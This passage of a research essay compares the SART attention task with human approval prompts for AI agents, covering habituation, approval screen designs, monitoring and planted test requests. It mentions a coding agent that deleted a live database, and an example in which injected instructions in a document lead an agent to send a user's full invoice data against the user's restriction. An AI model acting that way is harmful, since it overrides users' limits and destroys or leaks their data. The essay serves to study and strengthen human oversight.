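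When one button was right 90 per cent of the time, people did not noticeably slow down after commission errors, though they did in the other versions. Only 20 people did this version, so a modest slowing could have gone undetected.

### What would a two-key approval screen require?

A comparable approval screen would need at least two ways to approve, with the content of the request determining which was correct. Swapping the positions of the "approve" and "refuse" buttons would not be enough, because someone who looked only for the word "approve" would still be right nearly every time.

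The screen might instead ask whether the request would read, change or delete files, and continue only after a correct answer. The program can already identify the type of action, so it could detect many careless answers even when the request was harmless. Users would then find out, before any damage was done, that they had stopped reading, which ordinary prompts seldom allow.

The question users answer about a request would need to address whatever makes that request dangerous. In the two-button task, anyone who can tell whether a digit is above or below 5 also knows whether it is a 5. But a user could correctly answer that a request deletes files without noticing that they are the wrong files. Asking which folder the agent will delete would be better at preventing that mistake, but would not help with a harmful program in the right folder.

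The answers would also need to vary. If 90 per cent of an agent's requests are only to read files, "read" could become the new habitual response, and the benefit might be closer to that of the 90-10 version.

Researchers do not seem to have tested such a screen for AI agents. Typing a patient's initials is probably the closest equivalent, because the right answer changes from patient to patient. This may be why typing helped doctors more than a single click did, although typing also slowed them down.

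### Warnings and practice

People make fewer commission errors when they get reliable warnings of no-go trials. Bedi describes an experiment by Helton, Head and Russell in which 18 people did the SART with reliable warnings, unreliable warnings or none. Those with reliable warnings pressed faster and made fewer commission errors, but missed more go trials. Helton and colleagues think people may miss go trials deliberately, to rest briefly and regain control of their responses.

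Dang, Shaw and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Warning Cues*, tested 91 people with sounds that were 0, 60 or 100 per cent reliable at signalling a no-go trial. People responded faster and made fewer errors when the sounds were more reliable. The researchers concluded that reliability has to be high to noticeably affect the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Sounds that only remind people to concentrate have had mixed results. Seli notes that occasional alerts reduced errors in a 2004 study by Manly and colleagues, but that people also slowed down. In *Attention failures versus misplaced diligence* (2012), alerts increased errors and made response times more variable. A general reminder to be careful, shown alongside an agent's requests, might therefore do little good.

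Practice does not seem to remove the errors either. In 2014, Head and Helton had 18 people do a modified SART once a week for four weeks. Over the sessions, commission errors rose when people got faster and fell when they slowed down. The group was small, but the result gives little reason to expect experience alone to make someone better at catching harmful requests.

### Approving plans and prompting only for risky actions

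Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products available in April 2026. Fifteen had users approve individual actions while the agent worked, and 16 let users set limits, such as which folders the agent could use. The researchers found no product that adjusted its approval prompts to the risk of each action, though Anthropic now uses an automated check in place of most of Claude Code's prompts.

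Before starting work, some agents ask the user to approve a plan. This replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and approval is no longer almost always the right answer. Claude Code users reject about two plans in five, so they have a good reason to read each one. But a plan cannot list everything an agent will do, because the agent may discover new subtasks or encounter malicious instructions as it works. There also seems to have been no trial of whether users reject the dangerous plans.

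Prompting only for risky actions would make harmful requests a larger share of those users see. Suppose ten requests in 10,000 are harmful, and an automated check flags nine of these along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Users would then see about 109 prompts instead of 10,000, and roughly one in 12 would be harmful.

That is much better than one in 1,000, but it is close to the proportion of no-go trials in the SART, where people still make many errors at a fast pace. Most of the warnings would also be false alarms, unlike the reliable signals that helped people in the laboratory. The tenth harmful request would go ahead without anyone seeing it. Whether people would catch more harmful requests overall depends on how carefully they read the remaining prompts, which again does not seem to have been tested.

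Users can also reduce the number of prompts by choosing "always allow" or setting broad limits at the start. Wang, Li and Tian warn that these permissions tend to grow, because products have no systematic way to narrow them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they attribute to overly broad limits that let the agent write to live data during a development task.

### Showing the consequences

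A prompt that describes only the next action may leave out what makes that action harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, so even a careful reader could approve the request.

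Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and earlier steps. In the example, the screen would show that the agent built the attachment from the full invoice data. Users can open the records behind this statement to check it.

They then compared this screen with three others in a user study. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen, each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful.

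| What the screen showed | Approved harmful requests | Approved harmless requests | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

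Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full history, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a connection across several steps, each screen failed on seven of 30 decisions.

The consequence screen made people better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as less ready to approve. Signal detection measures calculated from the group totals show both changes. Sensitivity (d') rose from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the consequence screen, and c, which is higher when people are less ready to approve, rose from about -0.75 to -0.19. By contrast, waiting in the SART clearly affected only readiness to press. An approval prompt may leave out information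 that people need to judge the request, whereas in the SART they can see all they need from the digit.

However, the study provides little evidence about habitual approval. Participants had little time to form a habit in twelve decisions, and because half of the requests were harmful, they had good reason to keep reading. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habituation would become the main risk when harmful requests are rare, and call for studies that vary how often such requests occur.

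Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring program behind the screen without any human reviewers. It flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions. When the program blocked the actions it flagged or could not assess, one agent carried out harmful actions in six of 120 test runs instead of 52, and the number of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100. In those tests, the program had access to all of the agent's actions and records. When some records were missing, blocking everything it could not assess reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77 per cent. They suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The person would then get fewer prompts, each with a specific question to answer.

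## Which features of the task does an approval click share?

People make both SART presses and approval clicks over and over, and both are nearly always right. But unlike a SART digit, an approval prompt usually waits for an answer, takes longer to read and may leave out what the person needs to know, and a mistake may go unnoticed. A SART press also probably isn't a habit, because people are following an instruction they received a few minutes earlier. And approving without reading isn't always a lapse, since checking every request can take more time than it saves when a mistake would do little harm.

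### Seven features side by side

| | SART | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How rare the "no" case is | One trial in nine | Unknown, but probably far below one in 100 |
| Time between events | Always 1.15 seconds | Seconds to hours, and the prompt usually waits |
| Responses in use | One key, or no response | Approve, refuse and often others, such as "always allow" |
| Reading needed to identify the "no" case | A glance at one digit | Often several seconds, sometimes a look at other files |
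| Needed information in view | Always | Often incomplete |
| Feedback after an error | People nearly always notice at once | Often none, or much later |
| Option to switch it off | None | Common |

People make more SART errors as no-go trials become rarer, so if only rarity mattered, approval prompts should be at least as error-prone as the SART. But nobody seems to have run the task with one no-go trial in 1,000. The nearest evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40 per cent or more among untrained people when 10 per cent of trials or fewer contain a target. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches and found that people are very prone to miss extremely rare items. Such items matter in practice, since one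 sign of possible breast cancer appears in fewer than one mammogram in 2,000.

Rarity also limits what people can learn. A SART participant sees 25 no-go trials in 4.3 minutes. If one in 1,000 approval prompts were harmful, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would see a harmful one about every ten days. They would have little chance to learn what harmful prompts look like and few reminders that they exist.

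SART digits keep coming whether or not anyone responds, while most approval prompts wait for an answer, which makes a steady rhythm less likely. A SART participant whose attention wanders can go on pressing, but a distracted user may leave the prompt unanswered, which delays the work and approves nothing. Even to approve a request by habit, a person must notice that it has appeared.

In the SART, the right response to a 3 is to do nothing, whereas a person refusing a prompt usually has to press something else. Bedi found that adding a second button reduced commission errors, but people in those experiments needed both buttons regularly. A "refuse" button that people hardly ever need should reduce errors much less.

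Refusing can also be more work than approving. Salerno and colleagues recommend that programs let users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Without that option, the agent may try the same thing another way, and the user must answer another prompt. In the SART, by contrast, holding back takes no more effort than pressing, and the next digit appears either way.

A 3 also looks much the same every time and always means "hold back", so people may learn to stop when they see it. In the experiments in *Should I Stop or Should I Go?*, people responded to one category of words and held back for another. After the experimenters reversed the rule, people were slower to respond to the words they had previously held back for. A harmful request has no such fixed signal, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. The user has to read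 the details and understand what they mean for the current task.

Unlike an error in the SART, a mistaken approval can happen because details are missing, even when the user reads carefully. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected. Another could not tell what an agent's sub-agents (helpers that it starts and instructs itself) were doing. About 63 per cent of survey respondents had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed.

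Feedback on mistakes is slower and less reliable for approval clicks than in the SART. SART participants usually notice a wrong press without being told, whereas an agent's user may learn of a mistake only by inspecting the work. About three-quarters of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes themselves, and about half said they checked the result once the agent had finished. They would catch some bad approvals this way, but perhaps an hour and 50 prompts later. By then it may be hard to connect the damage with a particular click, so discovering it may do less to slow the next one.

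Finally, users can often switch off approval prompts, whereas SART participants cannot switch off the digits. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain tools, passwords or sensitive code off limits. Others wanted the prompts, and 22 per cent of survey respondents refused to give blanket permission at all. In Yan's experiment, people who could write standing rules for an agent chose "ask me" for most of them, and their rules blocked less overreach than either individual prompts or an automated reviewer. Switching prompts off is a deliberate decision, so the SART is of little use for studying it.

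### Is a SART press a habit?

Psychologists usually test for a habit by checking whether a trained response persists once the person or animal no longer wants its result. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it is full, which suggests that the sight of the lever is enough to trigger the press. The SART includes no such test. People press because the experimenter has just asked them to, and pressing remains correct for eight of the nine digits.

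Researchers have struggled to find clear evidence of new habits in people, even after long training. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suggested that people do form habits but usually replace the habitual response before making it. Over four days and 4,000 trials, they trained 22 people to press a different key for each of four unfamiliar symbols, then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit on responses, people learned the new arrangement in about 40 trials, no more slowly than after minimal practice, so by that measure they had formed no habit.

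The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key in time with the last one. The symbol appeared 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, people who had trained for four days often pressed the old key. In the first 300 milliseconds after an accurate response became possible, they pressed it 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice.

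Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a model in which the old response becomes ready first and the new one then replaces it. Leaving out guesses and lapses, the chance of a habitual error at time t is

P(old response) = F_old(t) × (1 - F_new(t))

where *F*(t) is the chance that a response is ready by then. If the old response were ready on 90 per cent of trials at some moment and the new one on 30 per cent, a person who had to respond at that moment would make a habitual error 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, of the time. A little later, with the new response ready on 95 per cent of trials, the figure would be at most 5 per cent.

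Another 14 people trained for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. They made more habitual errors than the four-day group even while learning the new arrangement with no time limit, and these errors were fast. Hardwick and colleagues think long practice had made people respond quickly even when they no longer needed to. This may be the most relevant result for approval prompts, which seldom impose a time limit either. A user with years of practice could click too soon because quick clicks have always worked.

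SART presses come after about 350 milliseconds, within the period when Hardwick and colleagues detected habits. But they found no sign of habit after minimal practice, and a SART participant has had 18 practice trials and at most 225 real ones. They also point out that pressing a different key differs from withholding a press. Someone may prepare a response out of habit and still manage not to start it.

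It seems to matter whether people must withhold a learned response or switch to another one. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026), people spent six days and 1,440 trials learning which of two responses to give to each of four pictures. The researchers then told 29 of them to stop responding to two of the pictures, which now led to something unwanted. Even with only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, these people held back about 83 per cent of the time, and having longer did not reliably help. Another 28 people had to swap responses for two pictures. They often gave the old response when hurried, but such errors fell by about 28 percentage points when they had more than a second.

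Caution may explain part of this contrast. People had to hold back on two of the four pictures, so they had good reason to hesitate, and when hurried they also failed to respond to about a fifth of the pictures that still required a response. SART participants almost always have to press, so they tend towards pressing. Rafei and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Du and Haith found that long practice made withholding harder only for associations that people had learned outside the laboratory, such as pairing the letter A with the number 1.

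*Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi, 2020) also used an association that people already had before the experiment. Twenty-five students did a go/no-go task with pictures of green and red traffic lights, and another 25 did it with blue and purple ones. One trial in six was a no-go trial. Each student did the task twice, with the meanings of the colours swapped the second time. Students made fewer commission errors when red meant stop than when green did, but it made no difference whether blue or purple meant stop.

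Students held back for green about as well as for blue or purple, but they held back especially well for red. The experiment may therefore show a habit of stopping at red more than a lifelong habit of going on green, though Ceceli and colleagues suspect that they had too few participants to detect extra errors for green. If the habit is one of stopping, the result is more hopeful for approvals, because it suggests that a signal with a long history of meaning "stop" can help people hold back.

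In a second experiment, some students saw an accuracy score before the colours were swapped, but they were still worse at holding back for green than for red. In a third, a score combined with a money reward removed the difference. Telling reviewers how well they are doing might therefore achieve little unless their performance has consequences.

An approval click is more plausibly a habit than a SART press is, since many users have been dismissing dialogs for years, but few experiments have tested this properly. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, people kept pressing "yes" after the text of a dialog told them to press "no". Habit could explain why they continued, but those who hadn't read the new text may have been acting deliberately, because they didn't know that anything had changed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) raises the same problem for laboratory tests: if people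 haven't fully grasped that an outcome has lost its value, researchers can mistake a deliberate action for a habit.

Vance and colleagues' app store study comes closer, because the students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse. To show that habit was responsible, researchers would also need a comparison group that knew the rule equally well but had little practice at accepting.

### Letting people take back a response

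Visual search is a slower comparison than the SART. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), 20 young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among up to 18 blurred grey pictures of objects. They pressed one key if they found a tool and another if they did not. The experimenters asked them to treat the job like airport security, where the line must keep moving but nothing dangerous may get through. Participants had no time limit but took less than three seconds on average.

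When people search for tools that are rarely present, answering "no tool" resembles approving a request, because the answer is nearly always right and a person can give it without having looked properly. Unlike in the SART, both answers need a key press, the person has to search for the exception, and the display stays up until they answer.

Half of the participants could also reverse their previous answer by pressing a third key during the next search. The table shows how often people missed a tool.

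| Share of searches with a tool | No chance to correct | Chance to correct, before corrections | Chance to correct, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people corrected more than 60 per cent of their misses. They must have seen the tool, or at least registered it by the time the next display came up, but they had already answered. Something similar probably happens in most SART errors, and it happened here even though nobody was rushing them.

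Rare targets may cause more misses even when people can correct themselves, although Fleck and Mitroff conclude that they do not. After corrections, people still missed 10 per cent of the rarest tools, compared with 4 per cent of the common ones, and ten people per group are too few to rule out a real difference.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could take back their answers. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* suggests that this is because, in many misses, the person never looks at the target before answering. A chance to correct the answer does not help someone who has not seen the target. According to the same paper, more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss are in places they did not look at directly.

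Slowing people down does not always help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. Neither making people respond more slowly nor having two people search together worked. Slower responses did help in the SART, where people don't have to search for the digit. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people in the search task might have waited before starting to look, or spent the time worrying about their speed. A delay on an approval prompt could fail in the same way if users spend it looking at something else.

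An "undo" button would not help users who never read the part that matters, and it cannot take back an email or a payment. The program would need to wait a few seconds before sending either.

Fleck and Mitroff are cautious about applying their result. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and see fewer than 100 a day, so hasty key presses probably explain few of their misses. Airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. Users who approve a stream of short requests work at roughly the screeners' pace, while users who review a long plan are more like radiologists.

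### When is it worth reading a request?

A person who approves without reading may be making a reasonable choice. Checking a request is worthwhile, on average, when

p × d × L > T

Here *p* is the share of requests that are bad, *d* the chance that checking catches a bad one, *L* the loss from letting one through and *T* the time a check takes. *L* and *T* are both in seconds. The left side is the loss that an average check prevents, and the right side is the time it takes.

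Suppose one request in 200 is bad, a check catches 60 per cent of bad requests, and each check takes 20 seconds. Then *L* must exceed 20 / (0.005 × 0.6), or about 6,700 seconds (1.9 hours). The table applies these made-up numbers to losses of different sizes.

| Loss from one bad request | Loss prevented by an average check | Is a 20-second check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.8 seconds | No |
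| 1.9 hours | 20 seconds | It breaks even |
| 8 hours | 86 seconds | Yes |
| 80 hours | 14 minutes | Yes |

Approving requests without reading them can therefore be sensible when an agent is tidying up a copy of some files, and a bad policy when it can delete the only copy. The same calculation shows why selective reading makes sense. If one deletion request in 20 were bad, checking deletion requests would save time overall whenever a mistake lost the user more than about 11 minutes. Many of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they looked harder at requests to write or delete, which is roughly in line with this calculation.

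Prompts that leave out information make checking less worthwhile because they lower *d*, the share of bad requests that a check catches. If *d* were only 20 per cent, the break-even loss would rise from 1.9 to 5.6 hours.

Better information takes longer to read, however. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people typically took 16.3 seconds with a short description and caught 45 per cent of harmful requests; with the screen that showed consequences, they took 33.2 seconds and caught 75.8 per cent. If one request in 200 were bad, the extra 16.9 seconds would be worthwhile only if approving a bad request did harm equivalent to losing more than about three hours. Both catch rates would probably be lower where harmful requests are rare.

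Users know none of these numbers well, and their experience can mislead them about *L*. If 99 of every 100 bad requests cause a loss of ten minutes each and the other causes a loss of 1,000 hours, the average loss is about ten hours, so by the figures above every request is worth checking. But a user could let dozens of bad requests through and see only small losses, so checking would seem a waste of time.

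The sum also leaves out the loss from mistakenly refusing harmless requests, and it assumes that the person who spends the time also bears the loss from a bad approval. An employee who approves an agent's payment without reading it may save 20 seconds of their own time while putting a customer's money at risk, so not reading would be a good policy only for the employee.

### What approval records could show

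Programs could record when each prompt appeared and when the user answered, which would let researchers run tests similar to those they have used with the SART.

In the SART, fast wrong presses have almost the same distribution of response times as fast right ones, which suggests that the digit did not affect them. One test is whether approval clicks show the same pattern. If a user approves prompts without regard to their content, their wrong approvals should take about as long as their right approvals of similar requests.

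Matching times would not prove that users approved without reading, because someone who reads every request with equal care but doesn't recognise the dangerous ones would also take the same time over both kinds. The length of the request can help separate these cases. At four words a second, a 40-word request takes ten seconds to read, so a person who approves it in one second has at most recognised its general appearance. Long times are harder to interpret, because the user may have been reading or doing something else.

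Another test is whether approvals speed up before a wrong one. In a search task without a time limit, Fleck and Mitroff found that people answered on average 231 milliseconds faster in the searches leading up to a missed tool than in those leading up to one they found. A researcher could make a similar comparison with approval records, using the speed of the few approvals before each wrong approval and before each correct refusal. Speeding up before wrong approvals would suggest that the user had drifted into approving without looking. If the user was equally fast all day, a settled policy of not reading would be more likely. A run of short, easy requests could also speed people up, so the comparison would have to account for the length and type of request.

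Fleck and Mitroff's participants also responded 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare tool than just before, although nobody told them they had missed it. A similar slowing after wrong approvals would suggest that users had begun to realise their mistake.

These tests require knowing which approvals were wrong, and ordinary records do not include that. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a way to get this information as part of a scheme for describing how much financial firms can rely on their AI agents. The firm would occasionally insert a proposed action that is wrong in some important respect but would do no lasting harm. The system would block the action whatever the reviewer decided, and the firm would record how many such actions reviewers caught. For example, a firm might test the reviewer of a loan agent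 with a form that gives the wrong income for an applicant.

The result would affect how the firm may describe its agent. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent counts as having a person approve every important action only if the records show real review. They would look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposed action, and whether the prompt names exactly what the action will affect. If reviewers approve by reflex, the firm must classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when it needs it, regardless of its settings. The scheme is a working draft without results.

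A firm would need to plant a fair number of requests to estimate a reviewer's catch rate reliably. If a reviewer caught 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. If they caught 60 out of 100, it could still be from 50 to 69 per cent.

Planting bad requests as tests also changes how reviewers behave. If one real request in 1,000 is bad and the firm makes one in 100 a test, reviewers will meet bad requests about 11 times as often as before, and will probably become more careful. Their catch rate would then overstate how well reviewers do in a workplace without tests. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted requests, especially if they all follow the same pattern.

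The extra care could be useful in itself. In Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments, the only measure that raised detection was adding short bursts with frequent targets and feedback on accuracy. People also raised more false alarms, so a firm that tried this should expect reviewers to refuse more harmless requests.

Planted requests would also allow a proper test of habit. A firm could tell reviewers to start refusing a kind of request they have always approved, check that everyone understands, and then plant a few. If experienced reviewers approved more of these than new reviewers who knew the rule just as well, and did so mostly when they answered fast, that would be good evidence of habit.
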